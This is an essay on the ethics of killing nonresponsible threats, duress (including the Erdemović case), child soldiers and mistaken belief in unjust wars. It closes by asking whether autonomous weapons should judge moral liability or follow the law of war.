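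### Preferring your own life

People who think you may kill the falling man sometimes appeal to self-preference. They argue that you and he are equally innocent, one of you has to die, and you are entitled to care more about your own life. McMahan replies that this argument would also justify killing a bystander. If you can rescue either yourself or a stranger, you may rescue yourself, but it doesn't follow that you may kill the stranger to save yourself.

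Some philosophers, including Quong, think that people may give their own lives extra weight even when deciding whether to kill. The encyclopedia raises the objection that this seems to permit a starving person to eat a baby. Defenders of the view add further principles to protect bystanders, but their verdicts still differ from common opinion in many cases. The view also implies that the falling man may fight back, since he has the same permission as you. McMahan counts this in the view's favour in his 1994 paper.

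In *What Follows from Defensive Non-Liability?*, Lang argues that a defender's own lack of liability does more to explain why she may fight than her attacker's liability does. That would help explain why you may kill the falling man. But someone who could save herself by killing a bystander isn't liable either, so the view needs some other reason for protecting bystanders.

### Violating a right without acting

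Thomson agrees that you may not kill bystanders, but thinks you may kill the falling man, because he will kill you and a bystander won't. It may sound odd to say that he will *kill* you when he does nothing but fall, but Thomson argues that if a piano and a safe fall off a roof and one of them lands on Alfred, we can ask which of them killed him, and the answer may be the piano. According to the encyclopedia, the rest of the reasoning is that the falling man has no right to kill you, so he has a duty not to. If he lands on you, he will fail in that duty and violate your right, so he has no right that you not kill him first.

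Critics compare the falling man to a boulder, which has no right to kill you either. The philosopher Frances Kamm suggests avoiding this problem by applying the reasoning only to moral agents. The falling man is a moral agent, even if he isn't exercising his agency as he falls. And people can fail in a duty without doing anything, as when someone forgets a lunch she had promised to attend. The parallel is imperfect because she could have written the lunch down, while he had no chance to do anything.

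People who are simply in the way pose a worse difficulty. Suppose you can escape a gunman only by running onto a bridge that holds one person, and this will topple the man already standing on it. Thomson says you may not do this. But if the man were standing there maliciously to stop you escaping, he would plausibly be liable, even though his body blocks your way equally in both cases. The encyclopedia reports the philosopher Helen Frowe's objection that if agency is irrelevant to whether someone violates a right, Thomson has to treat the two men alike.

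### Removing a threat and using a bystander

Frowe thinks you may often kill a nonresponsible threat. She denies that this is equivalent to killing a bystander, because she distinguishes *eliminative* killing, which removes a danger or obstacle that someone presents, from *exploitative* killing, which makes use of the person. If you grab a bystander as a shield, you exploit her, because without her you would have no shield. If you shoot a man who is falling onto you, you only eliminate him, because you would be safe if he vanished. Exploitative killing is harder to justify, so it could be wrong to kill the bystander and permissible to kill the falling man.

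McMahan (2018), in *Nonresponsible Killers*, replies with a case in which a killing is eliminative but still seems wrong. A murderer is about to shoot his victim, and an innocent woman is standing between them. The victim's gun is too weak to shoot through her, so he would have to kill her first and then the murderer. He would not be using her, since he would be better off if she had never been there. Frowe agrees that he may not kill her. In Frowe's terms the woman is not a bystander, because her presence adds to his danger, but McMahan can make the same argument with the woman in place of a bystander.

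Frowe then has to explain how the falling man differs from the woman. She says that he is going to kill someone directly, and that people must make greater sacrifices to avoid killing than to avoid endangering others indirectly. The victim or anyone else may enforce that duty. The duty does not require someone who does not intend the threat to accept death, so any harm beyond what it requires needs a lesser-evil justification, much as in Bazargan's treatment of the careful driver. McMahan answers that a man falling helplessly cannot have a duty not to land on anyone, because nobody has a duty to do the impossible. If he could steer away with a reasonable sacrifice and refused, he would be liable, but only because he would then be responsible.

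McMahan also objects that Frowe's view makes too much depend on timing. Suppose an unconscious man has landed on the victim and damaged a vital organ, and a surgeon can save the victim only by transplanting one of the man's organs, which will kill him. McMahan thinks this would clearly be wrong. Yet on Frowe's view, the surgeon could permissibly have saved the victim by killing the man just before he landed. McMahan doubts that a moment can matter so much, and infers that both killings are wrong. I don't think the timing alone supports that conclusion, because the landing also changes what the surgeon would be doing, from removing a danger to using the man's body, and McMahan accepts that using people is generally worse. He also admits that most people would probably judge the two killings differently.

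### An intuition McMahan shares and rejects

If the equivalence argument is sound, you have to let the falling man crush you. In *Child Soldiers*, McMahan says he shares the belief that you may kill a nonresponsible threat, but calls it "indefensible". He suspects that we hold it because we confuse what is permissible with what we would excuse, and because we carry over our confidence from the far more common cases in which the attacker is culpable. He adds in his 1994 paper that a rule permitting self-defence against almost any attacker is probably useful, because victims can seldom be certain that an attacker is innocent.

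McMahan tests the intuition with two cases. In the first, a villain holds a gun to your head and orders you to kill an unconscious woman. Most people think it would be wrong to obey, though perhaps not blameworthy. In the second, the villain puts you at the bottom of a well, throws you a weapon and drops the same unconscious woman on top of you. Most people think you may kill her. In both cases the villain forces you to choose between her life and yours, and the only difference is whether he threatens you with a gun or with her falling body. McMahan sees no moral difference between the cases and trusts the judgment about the first, which implies that killing her in the second would also be wrong.

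Someone who is sure that you may kill the falling man could use that belief as a "fulcrum" to dislodge the belief that you may not kill a bystander. Otsuka considers this reply in a later book, according to the blog post *Libertarianism without inequality (4)* (2003). McMahan answered in 1994 that permission to kill bystanders would be even more repugnant. His answer compares the strength of two intuitions without proving either, but it is hard to disagree with. Tadros, whose earlier work Frowe draws on, has since changed his mind and accepts that killing a nonresponsible threat is generally wrong.

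### Defending other people

A lesser-evil justification could still permit killing a nonresponsible threat. McMahan thinks it is clear that a third party may kill one innocent attacker to save ten victims. In a war, the greater harm prevented might be the victory of an unjust cause. But a drugged fighter keeps his right not to be killed, so his opponents have to show restraint. *Child Soldiers* suggests that a commander facing nonresponsible fighters might have to choose tactics that will predictably get more of his own soldiers killed.

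A machine has no life of its own, so self-preference cannot justify its use of force. Even Thomson denies that you may kill an aggressor to save your wallet or your hat, whether or not he is at fault. If a drugged man shoots at an unmanned vehicle, he threatens only property, and the vehicle may not kill him to save itself unless people's lives depend on the vehicle. The vehicle can also wait longer than a human guard could, so killing him will less often be necessary.

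A machine that protects people acts as a third party, and the theories differ on what third parties may do, even where they give victims the same permissions. On Thomson's view, anyone may kill the falling man on your behalf. On Frowe's, according to McMahan, an onlooker who can do so without any sacrifice is required to. If your permission to kill him rests on self-preference, it extends only to people with special ties to you, such as your parents, and it is unclear whether you could transfer it to a machine as you might to a bodyguard. McMahan thinks an onlooker may not kill one nonresponsible person to save another. If a machine is guarding one person against ten drugged attackers, Thomson's view permits it to kill all ten, while McMahan's normally does not permit it to kill any of them.

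## Duress, mistaken belief and youth

A person who is drugged or falling can pose a threat without being at all responsible for it, but soldiers rarely have an excuse that strong. A conscript may fight because his officers will shoot him if he refuses, because his government has lied to him about the war, or because he is a child who does what adults tell him. He still acts, and he usually knows that he is trying to kill people. These excuses clearly reduce his blame, but it is less clear how far they reduce his responsibility, and with it his liability.

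Writers define "responsible" differently, which is part of the difficulty. For McMahan, an excuse can remove all of a person's blame and still leave him responsible, as with the careful driver. Sutherland (2023), in *The Spectrum of Liability to Defensive Harm*, follows the philosopher P. F. Strawson and counts people as responsible when it is appropriate to praise or blame them. On this definition, coercion, ignorance and immaturity reduce responsibility itself. A system that combined Sutherland's definition of responsibility with McMahan's rule about liability would in effect apply the culpability criterion, which McMahan rejects.

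### Threats that justify and threats that excuse

A threat can make an act permissible if the act does much less harm than carrying out the threat would. A bank clerk who hands over the money because a robber is pointing a gun at her does nothing wrong, so she needs no excuse. If the robber instead orders her to shoot a customer, the threat seems to be at most an excuse, as when McMahan's villain orders you to kill the unconscious woman.

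The difference affects how much force others may use against the person under duress. The clerk who hands over the money is not liable to any harm, so a guard may not shoot her to save the cash. If she aims at the customer, he may defend himself, because her excuse does not take away his right to live. He might have to use less force than he could against a willing murderer, although Quong uses his example of the two muggers to question whether mild coercion makes any difference.

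If a stronger man forces your finger down on a trigger, you have not acted at all. A threat gives you a reason to act but leaves the choice to you. The British judge Lord Kilbrandon described giving in to a threat as "a calculated decision to do what he knows to be wrong". Terror might leave someone unable to deliberate, and he would then resemble McMahan's drugged attacker. Otherwise, someone who kills under duress is still responsible to some degree.

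Sutherland uses an example to show how much duress matters. A dictator who rules by fear orders his reluctant soldiers to invade a neighbouring country, which can stop the invasion by killing either the soldiers or the dictator. Most of us would choose to kill the dictator. Sutherland infers that the dictator is liable and that the soldiers are less liable or not liable at all. But killing the dictator takes one life instead of many, so we might prefer it even if everyone were equally liable. A fairer test would involve one coerced soldier and one person coercing him.

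### The Erdemović case

The best-known legal decision on duress and killing is *Prosecutor v. Dražen Erdemović* (1997), from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). On 16 July 1995, after the fall of Srebrenica, the Bosnian Serb army sent Erdemović, a 23-year-old soldier, and seven others to a farm in eastern Bosnia. By his account, they learned only when they arrived that they were to shoot busloads of Muslim men and boys who had surrendered. The decision reports that he refused and was told to hand over his rifle and stand in line with the victims. He also feared for his wife and baby son. The squad shot the prisoners in groups of about ten for five hours, killing around 1,200. Erdemović thought he had killed about seventy.

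Erdemović also said that he had tried to save one man, who had helped Serbs, but that the commander wanted no witnesses. Then a lieutenant colonel ordered the men to help kill another 500 prisoners in a public building. Erdemović refused again, this time with the support of three comrades, and did not have to take part. A soldier's ability to refuse an order can therefore depend on whether his comrades support him.

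Erdemović pleaded guilty to a crime against humanity, and in 1996 the tribunal sentenced him to ten years in prison. The trial judges gave no weight to duress because nobody had corroborated his story. His lawyer objected that they had believed his confession to the shootings without corroboration. The appeal judges ruled three to two that duress is not a complete defence for a soldier who kills innocent people in a war crime or a crime against humanity. They also found that he had not understood what he was pleading guilty to, and sent the case back.

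In 1998 Dražen Erdemović pleaded guilty to a violation of the laws or customs of war. The prosecution now agreed that he had acted under threat of death, and the judges accepted this as fact in the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Dražen Erdemović* (1998). They treated the duress as a mitigating factor and sentenced him to five years in prison, as the International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Dražen Erdemović* records.

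Two of the majority judges, Gabrielle Kirk McDonald and Lal Chand Vohrah, explained their reasons in a joint opinion (ICTY, 1997). They surveyed national laws and found general agreement that duress makes a person less blameworthy, but none on whether it can be a complete defence to killing. The criminal codes of continental Europe generally allow the defence for any crime. English law has long refused it for murder, on the ground that a man "ought rather to die himself, than kill an innocent".

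McDonald and Vohrah then considered the effects of the rule, quoting British judges who feared that a complete defence would let the leader of a violent gang give his followers immunity from the law simply by threatening them. They thought the concern even more serious in war, where the followers are soldiers with automatic weapons. This is a reason to convict people like Erdemović, but it has little bearing on liability to defensive force, such as whether one of the prisoners could justifiably have shot him at the farm.

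Antonio Cassese, who presided over the appeal, disagreed with the majority on duress. Cassese (1997), in *Separate and Dissenting Opinion of Judge Cassese*, argued that international law allows the defence even for killing, under strict conditions:

- The person faces an imminent threat of serious and irreparable harm to his own life or limb, or his family's.
- He has no other adequate way to avoid it.
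- The crime is not out of proportion to the threatened harm.
- He did not bring the situation on himself, for instance by joining a unit that he knew, or should have known, was committing such crimes.

Cassese accepted that someone who kills an innocent person to save himself normally fails the third condition. But he made an exception for cases in which other people would have killed the victims anyway, because refusing would then add a death and save nobody. He imagined a van driver who unknowingly takes prisoners to their execution. When they arrive, the executioners want to implicate him so that he will keep quiet, and they order him to shoot one of the prisoners or die. Cassese thought the law should not demand martyrdom of him. A token sentence would not solve the problem, because a conviction would still mean that he should have acted differently. Cassese also wanted courts to consider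 a soldier's rank, since a private is less likely than an officer to have a real choice.

This argument combines a justification with an excuse. If the prisoners will die whatever the driver does, shooting one of them may be the lesser evil. If we cannot reasonably expect anyone to accept death, the driver may have an excuse even though he acts wrongly. Another of Cassese's examples relies more on the excuse. A camp prisoner who has been starved and beaten for months must either kill a fellow inmate, who will soon be beaten to death anyway, or have his own eyes gouged out. A court could acquit on either ground, so a machine could not infer from an acquittal whether the killer had been liable to attack.

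Suppose an armed peacekeeper had reached the farm in time to stop the massacre. If the threat to Erdemović justified his shooting the prisoners, then on McMahan's criterion he was no more liable than the tactical bomber, and the peacekeeper would have had to stay neutral. If the threat only excused him, the peacekeeper could have shot him. The second answer is much easier to believe. It also fits Cassese's reasoning, because the prisoners' deaths would no longer have been inevitable once the peacekeeper could save them, so the exception would not have applied.

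The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, departs from the ICTY majority. States adopted it in July 1998, four months after Erdemović's final sentence. Under Article 31, a person is not criminally responsible for conduct resulting from a threat of imminent death, or of continuing or imminent serious bodily harm, to himself or someone else, if he meets two conditions. He must act necessarily and reasonably to avoid the threat, and he must not intend to cause a greater harm than the one he is trying to avoid.

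Article 31 makes no exception for killing, so a defendant like Erdemović could at least raise the defence. But it gives courts no method for comparing the harms. Seventy deaths are a greater harm than the deaths of one man and his family, unless the court excludes deaths that would have happened anyway. "Criminally responsible" is also a legal term, so a defendant acquitted under Article 31 could still be responsible in McMahan's sense.

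### Believing that an unjust war is just

A soldier in an unjust war may be wrong about the facts, for instance because his government falsely told him that the enemy attacked first. Or he may know the facts and draw the wrong moral conclusion, perhaps that an ancient claim to a province justifies invading it. In either case, his excuse is weak if he could easily have learned better and never tried. The hardest case is a soldier who has thought about the war and whose available evidence all suggests that it is just. Earlier writers called this "invincible ignorance".

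*Child Soldiers* suggests that a soldier who acts on a reasonable but mistaken belief is a nonresponsible threat. McMahan argues that because the belief is reasonable, the soldier either acts permissibly or is fully excused. Either way, he is not responsible for the unjust threat he poses, so he is not liable to be killed.

McMahan's 2005 paper suggests a different answer. The resident who mistakes an innocent man for a murderer is blameless too, but McMahan holds him liable because he knows that he is attacking someone. A soldier also knows this, and he probably knows that soldiers on both sides of most wars believe in their cause and that they cannot all be right. On this reading, he is not to blame because he was mistaken, but he is still responsible, so he is liable to a reduced degree.

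The second reading fits better with the rest of McMahan's theory. *Child Soldiers* infers "not responsible" from "fully excused", but the case of the careful driver depends on distinguishing the two. The first reading may still be right, though, about a soldier whose evidence is so good that he is more like the man with the rigged phone. A soldier who has only his own government's word that his war is just may be blameless, but the possibility that it is unjust is hardly remote.

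A government usually tells all its soldiers the same story, so the choice between these readings can change the verdict on a whole army. If invincible ignorance removes responsibility and is common, the just side faces thousands of soldiers who are not liable, which makes Lazar's responsibility dilemma worse. If it only reduces responsibility, the just side may fight these soldiers but should use more restraint.

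The Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria took a similar view in the sixteenth century. In a passage that *Child Soldiers* quotes, he considers Native Americans who attack the Spanish out of an unfounded but excusable fear. He says the Spanish may protect themselves but must do as little harm as they can, because the attackers' "understandable fears made them innocent".

### The abducted boy

McMahan's main example in *Child Soldiers* is hypothetical, but he says it is not untypical. Armed men enter a village and threaten to kill an eight-year-old boy or his parents unless he kills his best friend in front of everyone. After he does it, they take him to a camp, where they brutalise and indoctrinate him. The killing dulls his conscience and cuts him off from his village, so he comes to depend on his captors. When he is 11 or 12, they give him drugs and a light automatic weapon and send him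 to fight for an unjust cause.

If all this has left a child soldier without the moral resources to resist an order to fight, he is a nonresponsible threat and so not liable. But McMahan gives several reasons to doubt that most child soldiers are like this. Even a brutalised child may be able to see that indiscriminate killing is wrong, and child soldiers often have to kill indiscriminately, for example when they help to destroy villages. Parents treat children as responsible to some extent, since they react differently when a child torments the cat than when the dog chases it. And "child soldier" covers everyone under 18, yet a 17-year-old's capacity for moral judgment differs little from that of a 19-year-old in a regular army.

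The first of these reasons is strongest when the order is to massacre villagers. It is weaker when a child has to fight enemy soldiers, because whether that is wrong depends on whether the war is just, which many adults cannot judge either.

Sutherland also cites studies finding that even preschool children can tell moral rules from social conventions, and notes that many child soldiers enlist without being forced, in some cases more than half. In 2020, 22.1 per cent of recruits to the British armed forces were under 18, and it would be odd to say that none of them were responsible for anything they did as soldiers. Sutherland adds that former child soldiers often feel guilty, as though they held themselves responsible.

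It is uncertain how much a former child soldier's guilt shows about his responsibility. Thomason (2015), in *Guilt and Child Soldiers*, discusses Arn Chorn-Pond, whom the Khmer Rouge forced as a child to strip prisoners before killing them. He knows that they would have killed him if he had refused, but still thinks of himself as both a perpetrator and a victim. Thomason argues that children like him partly endorse their captors' intentions out of fear, and later feel guilty about having done so. On this account, their guilt is appropriate because it reaffirms their commitment to morality, but it need not be self-blame. If so, Chorn-Pond's guilt is better evidence of the moral agent he has become than of how responsible he was at the time.

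### Brain development and the ages of 15 and 18

Seeking a scientific basis for the effect of youth on culpability, Fagan, Hirstein and Sifferd (2016) argue in *Child Soldiers, Executive Functions, and Culpability* that a fully responsible person needs mature *executive functions*, the mental processes we use to make plans, hold back impulses and control our emotions. These depend mainly on the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Some mature during adolescence, but others, including planning and the ability to delay gratification, keep developing into early adulthood. Adolescents have particular trouble when their emotions are strong, as they usually are in combat. Laurence Steinberg, a psychologist they cite, estimates that executive functions normally mature somewhere between the ages of 15 and 22.

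Fagan and colleagues call a child soldier's culpability "doubly reduced" because his abilities are immature and violent adults have shaped his character while it was still forming. Ordinary duress makes someone act against his values, but years of indoctrination can change a child's values, so that eventually nobody needs to threaten him. An outsider might then mistake him for a willing fighter, and a machine that looked only for a current threat of punishment would too.

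International law uses two ages. The Rome Statute makes it a war crime to recruit children under 15, and the International Criminal Court cannot try anyone for a crime committed before the age of 18. Fagan and colleagues point out that the second rule only limits what the court may do and leaves national courts free to prosecute younger people. They propose a common standard with three stages:

- Under 15, a court should always presume that a child soldier was incapable of forming criminal intent.
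- From 15 to 17, it should presume the same unless there is good evidence against it.
- From 18, it should presume that he was capable, but let him show otherwise.

Evidence that a 16-year-old carried out a complicated plan, for example, would count against him more if the plan was his own than if he was under heavy pressure to follow someone else's.

These stages are about punishment. A court can hear experts, take months over a decision, and decline to convict if it is unsure. A soldier facing an armed boy has none of these options, and may not be able to tell the boy's age. The recruitment age has even less to do with a child's liability, because it exists to restrain adults. A 14-year-old whom no court would convict might still understand what he is doing well enough to be slightly responsible for it.

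The law of war allows soldiers to attack a child who is fighting just as they would an adult, and military doctrine has only begun to address the problem of child soldiers. In 2017 the Canadian armed forces issued a doctrine note on preparing troops to face them, which keeps the troops' right to use lethal force in self-defence.

### How partial liability changes what opponents may do

McMahan concludes in *Child Soldiers* that most child soldiers are liable to attack, but much less so than adults. As with any combatant who is only slightly responsible, this reduced liability affects how much harm is proportionate. In practice, it mainly affects how much risk attackers must take to do less harm.

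Suppose a unit can clear a position either by shelling it from a safe distance or by surrounding it and calling on the fighters to surrender, at some risk to itself. The unit may have little reason to take that risk if the fighters are fully responsible adults, but it may have to if they are children. If surrounding the position would be hopeless, the unit may be permitted to shell it even though the fighters are children.

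Sutherland rejects Bazargan's combination of partial liability and a lesser-evil justification, agreeing with the philosopher Uwe Steinhoff that the lesser-evil justification is then enough on its own, which makes liability redundant. This isn't quite fair to Bazargan, since partial liability leaves less harm for the lesser-evil justification to cover.

In Sutherland's own view, the attacker's degree of liability determines when the defender must start accepting burdens for his sake. Suppose someone is falling down a well towards you, and you could either vaporise him with a ray gun or catch him and break your arm. Sutherland thinks you have to catch him. If you owe that much to someone who is not responsible at all, you plausibly owe something to someone who is only partly responsible.

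Many people already think that soldiers should take risks to protect civilians. Sutherland cites an article in which Walzer and the philosopher Avishai Margalit argue that soldiers under fire from a rooftop should not call in an air strike that may kill everyone in the building. Walzer and Margalit say the soldiers should instead get close enough to find out who is inside, or to aim at the gunmen directly. Sutherland wants child soldiers to have a similar special status.

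### Justice or mercy

McMahan himself doubts whether soldiers owe children this restraint. In *Child Soldiers* he imagines that you take a drug, expecting only a pleasant high, but it makes you hallucinate and attack an innocent man. You are normally kind, and anyone might have made the same mistake. Still, you are slightly responsible for the fact that one of you must die, and he is not responsible at all. It is therefore arguably permissible for him to kill you, just as McMahan thinks the pedestrian may kill the careful driver.

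If the same is true in war, soldiers with a just cause don't have to sacrifice even one of their own lives to spare several slightly responsible children. Third parties should even take the soldiers' side. McMahan calls this "a harsh doctrine" and suggests that we resist it because the fighters are children, who have hardly had a chance at life and whom adults have already terribly wronged. In that case, our motive may be mercy, which might not be morally required. He reaches no firm conclusion and knows of no formula for resolving such conflicts.

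Sutherland replies that having only two possible outcomes in these cases doesn't show that liability has only two levels. The degree matters as soon as there is a third option. Suppose a child is pointing a gun at an adult soldier, who can either shoot the child at no risk to himself or wrestle him to the ground at a moderate risk of injury. Sutherland argues that the soldier must wrestle the child, even if he risks a broken arm, but may shoot a fully responsible adult in the same position. We would blame the soldier for shooting the child, so restraint must be a duty of justice, although other considerations can outweigh it.

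McMahan and Sutherland disagree less than they seem to. McMahan accepts that proportionality can require restraint when a soldier can avoid killing by taking on a lesser harm, and Sutherland accepts that the soldier may kill the child if that is the only way to save his own life. But Sutherland goes too far in extending this permission to children who are not responsible at all, on the ground that the aggressor is still more responsible than the victim. If neither is responsible, they do not differ in responsibility, and the equivalence argument about falling men and drugged attackers applies.

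Sutherland's pair of cases also does not separate justice from mercy, because the two fighters differ in both age and responsibility. A better comparison would be between the child and an adult so badly coerced and deceived that he is no more responsible than the child. If the soldier owes both the same restraint, their reduced responsibility explains it. If he owes it only to the child, McMahan is probably right about mercy. Sutherland accepts that adults with reduced responsibility are also less liable, but says that soldiers can assume reduced responsibility in a child and normally cannot in an adult. A machine that has the relevant facts does not need that assumption, so on Sutherland's account it should treat the child and the coerced adult alike.

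### The conscript at the checkpoint

Suppose a country has invaded its neighbour without a just cause. It has conscripted a 17-year-old and put him on guard at a checkpoint, with orders to shoot any enemy soldier who approaches. If he disobeys, his officers will execute him. A patrol from the invaded country needs to use the road. How far do his excuses protect him?

Duress is the strongest of these excuses. The threat against him is real, and he did not put himself in this position. Duress may even make it permissible for him to stand at the barrier and check papers, if that does little harm. But it does not justify shooting soldiers who are defending their country. Even Cassese's exception would not cover him, because nobody else would kill the soldiers if he refused. If he is ready to fire on the patrol, duress reduces his responsibility for the threat he poses but does not remove it.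 If he has secretly decided to let the patrol through, he does not threaten it.

His age by itself adds little to his excuse. He is old enough that recruiting him was not the war crime of recruiting children, and he is too young for the International Criminal Court to try, but the patrol can't infer from either fact how responsible he is. McMahan would see hardly any difference between him and a conscript of 19. Age matters more for its effect on the other excuses, since a frightened adolescent may be worse than an adult at resisting threats, questioning what his officers tell him, or thinking of a way to escape.

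The example leaves out what he believes about the war, which could matter a great deal. If all the evidence he has supports his government's story, his mistake may remove his blame for fighting. If he knows the invasion is unjust, he does not have that excuse.

A system that scored each of these excuses separately and added the scores would often excuse too much. If the guard believes in the war and would have guarded the road willingly, the threat of execution is not why he is there, so duress excuses him less. If only the threat keeps him there, a mistaken belief about the war does little to explain what he does. People can have both motives, though. The system would also count some of the same facts twice if it gave him full credit both for his youth and for being easily frightened.

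Even together, his excuses probably do not make him a nonresponsible threat, since he is sane, controls his rifle and knows what it does. He is slightly responsible, so the patrol should go around him or call on him to surrender if it can do so at moderate risk. If he is about to fire and nothing else will stop him, McMahan and Sutherland would permit the patrol to kill him, while Bazargan would also require a lesser-evil justification. The patrol would not have to take the same risks for a 30-year-old volunteer who knew that the invasion was unjust. The abducted boy would not be liable at all if he really could not resist his orders.

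## Whether a machine should apply moral liability or the law of war

Under the law of war, the patrol may shoot the 17-year-old conscript at the checkpoint because he is an enemy combatant who has neither surrendered nor been wounded too badly to fight. It makes no difference that his officers would execute him for leaving his post, or that his country started the war. A machine could follow this rule while knowing almost nothing about him, but on the revisionist view it would sometimes kill people who are not liable to be killed.

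Critics of autonomous weapons usually worry that the weapons will break the law of war, for example by mistaking a child's toy gun for a real one. Eggert (2022), in *Handle With Care*, argues that even a weapon that never broke the law could kill wrongfully on a massive scale. The argument has roughly four steps:

1. The law of war permits soldiers to kill people who have kept their moral right not to be killed.
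2. What justifies this permission is that soldiers are human. They act under duress, in fear for their lives and with poor information.
3. Machines do not have these limits in the relevant sense.
4. So the permission does not carry over to killing by machines.

Eggert illustrates the first step with Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The law of war permits Russian soldiers to kill the Ukrainians defending their country, and to cause civilian deaths as a side effect if those deaths are proportionate to the military advantage Russia gains. Eggert calls this morally absurd because no harm is proportionate to an unjust goal.

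The first step is fairly secure for civilians, whose immunity even the orthodox theory recognises. It is less secure for soldiers, because if Walzer is right, a Russian who kills a Ukrainian soldier in combat does not wrong him. So the part of the argument about soldiers will persuade only those who already reject the moral equality of combatants.

### What the law's permission rests on

Eggert gives several reasons for the law's equal treatment of the two sides. Some concern soldiers, who often can't tell which of their enemies have kept their rights, and some of whom are fighting under duress or because their government lied to them. It would be unfair to forbid blameless people to defend their lives. Eggert also mentions that it is often hard to establish which side has a just cause, and that a law treating the sides differently might destabilise an already fragile system. Eggert sets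 this last worry aside, but it counts against the second step because it has nothing to do with human weakness.

If the law allowed only the just side to attack, both sides would still fight, because nearly every government says its cause is just. Soldiers who expected a court to condemn them simply for fighting would also have less to lose by shooting prisoners. Equal rules give each side a reason to accept restraints that it would not accept alone. This remains true if machines do the fighting, because the threat of prosecution still affects the officers who deploy them. Human limits therefore explain only part of why the law lets both sides attack, and the need for rules that both sides will follow explains much of the rest.

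This objection applies to rules that differ between the two sides, but stricter rules can be the same for both. Eggert suggests two such rules. One would prohibit machines from targeting people at all, and the other would let them use only non-lethal means against people, such as sound waves or lasers that do not blind. Eggert also considers a separate body of law under which machines could harm only people who are overwhelmingly likely to be liable. That rule would have the same wording for both sides, but applying it would require deciding whose cause was just. Eggert thinks having different laws for different kinds of weapon is impracticable, and would rather give human rights law a larger role in war generally.

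The third step is right about fear and duress. A robot has no life to defend and no family for its commander to threaten, and nobody can sensibly blame or excuse it. But poor information doesn't only excuse a soldier who shoots the wrong person. It is also a reason not to adopt a rule that nobody could follow. If a machine can't tell a conscript from a volunteer, it can't apply a rule that distinguishes them, whether or not anyone would blame it for the mistake.

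### The weapon and the people who use it

The most direct objection to the argument is that a machine needs no permission, because it is only a weapon. Wood (2026) notes in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence, and argues that only people can act. An autonomous weapon "executes processes" that somebody has started, much as a guided missile does. The legal duties fall on the person who launches it, who may still be under duress, wrong about the war, or unsure who is in the target area.

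Eggert anticipates this objection, including the case of an army that deploys such weapons in the mistaken belief that its cause is just. Eggert replies that a law suitable for human conduct need not be suitable for machine conduct, and that robots should not operate under a law that permits killing innocent people without a sound moral justification. This comes close to repeating the conclusion. Eggert would need to show that the person who launches a machine loses his excuses when the machine selects the target.

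An officer who launches a weapon from a distant headquarters loses some excuses, because he is in no immediate danger and may have hours to think. He cannot plead the terror of an infantryman clearing a trench. The law already makes some allowance for such differences. Under what Wood calls the "Rendulic rule", a court judges a commander by the information reasonably available to him at the time. An infantryman who can see that an enemy is too badly wounded to fight must spare him, while a pilot who cannot see this has not broken the law by firing.

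But the officer is safe and has time to think because he is far away, not because the weapon is autonomous. Someone who directs artillery or flies a drone by remote control has the same advantages. And distance does not help an officer whose government has lied about the war. Eggert's argument therefore supports a stricter standard for everyone who kills from safety more than it supports a special law about machines.

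A special law for machines could also lead to more civilian deaths. Wood imagines an enemy command centre in a city, where between five and ten civilians usually work alongside the soldiers. The building is so important that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. A precision-guided bomb would kill everybody inside. A small armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons would kill the soldiers and between three and five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle. Wood argues that the law requires the attacker to choose the drone. If a stricter law for machines ruled out the drone but not the bomb, more civilians would die. Eggert could answer that bombing the building is also wrong if the attacker's cause is unjust, but that objection applies to the attack whichever weapon is used.

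### Who tells the machine which side is just

In the checkpoint example, the guard's country was the invader. Suppose instead that the patrol belongs to the invading army and the guard is about to fire on it, with everything else about him the same. He then poses no unjust threat, because the soldiers he is aiming at are liable to the harm. He is not liable to be killed, and he needs no excuse because he is doing nothing wrong.

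This is why the justice of the cause matters most in judging liability in war. It usually determines whether a soldier is liable at all, though there are exceptions, such as a soldier in a just war who sets out to massacre civilians. Duress, youth and mistaken belief affect only how liable a soldier on the unjust side is. A machine that is wrong about the cause will therefore misjudge nearly everyone in both armies, while an error about one guard's age may make its verdict on that guard somewhat too harsh or too lenient.

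No sensor can detect which side is just, so someone has to tell the machine, most likely the government that owns it. Hardly any government would tell its machine that its own war was unjust, so the machines of both armies would treat enemy soldiers as liable and their own soldiers as innocent. In practice, this would closely resemble the moral equality of combatants, even though each machine used a theory that denies it.

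No impartial authority exists to tell the machine which war is just. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins observe in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that no international body can both rule definitively on that question and enforce its ruling. The machine might instead work out the answer from evidence about the war, but a government fighting an unjust war would have little reason to deploy a weapon that might judge its war unjust, and could control much of the evidence the weapon received.

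The damage from a wrong judgment of liability depends on how the machine uses it, and could be terrible if such judgments replaced the law of war. Lazar argues that many civilians are as responsible for their country's war as some of its soldiers are, so an invader's machine might classify civilians on the defending side as liable and attack them. The law forbids attacking civilians unless they take a direct part in the fighting, even if they support the war in other ways.

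If the machine instead obeyed the law and used liability only as a further reason to hold fire, a mistake about whose cause was just could not lead it to attack anyone the law protects. Considering liability might even do some good despite such a mistake. An invader's machine that wrongly treated the 17-year-old defender as part of an unjust army would still take into account that he was young and under threat of death. It would therefore class him as only slightly liable and accept some risk to capture him. The machine would be right to spare him, although the correct reason is that he is not liable at all.

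A general AI model that answers questions has an easier task, because it does not have to assume that either side is just. If an officer asks about the guard, the model can explain that the guard is partly liable if his side's war is unjust and not liable if it is just. The officer will probably be sure which applies, and may be wrong, but the answer makes clear that the guard's liability depends on it.

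### Disabling instead of killing

A separate argument would restrain machines without requiring any judgment about the cause or the person. Wood, in *The Problem with Killer Robots*, accepts all the claims that supporters make for lethal autonomous weapons, including that robots will aim better than soldiers, process information faster, and not kill out of anger or revenge. Because losing a robot matters far less than losing a person, a robot that is unsure what somebody is holding can go closer and look. Wood argues that a machine with these abilities would rarely need to kill anyone.

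An army usually wins by inflicting casualties, and in military usage a casualty is anyone who can no longer fight, dead or alive. A robot with excellent aim could inflict casualties by shooting soldiers in the arms, legs or lower torso. Some would still die, but far fewer than if it shot to kill. If disabling a soldier achieves as much as killing him, killing him is unnecessary and therefore wrong.

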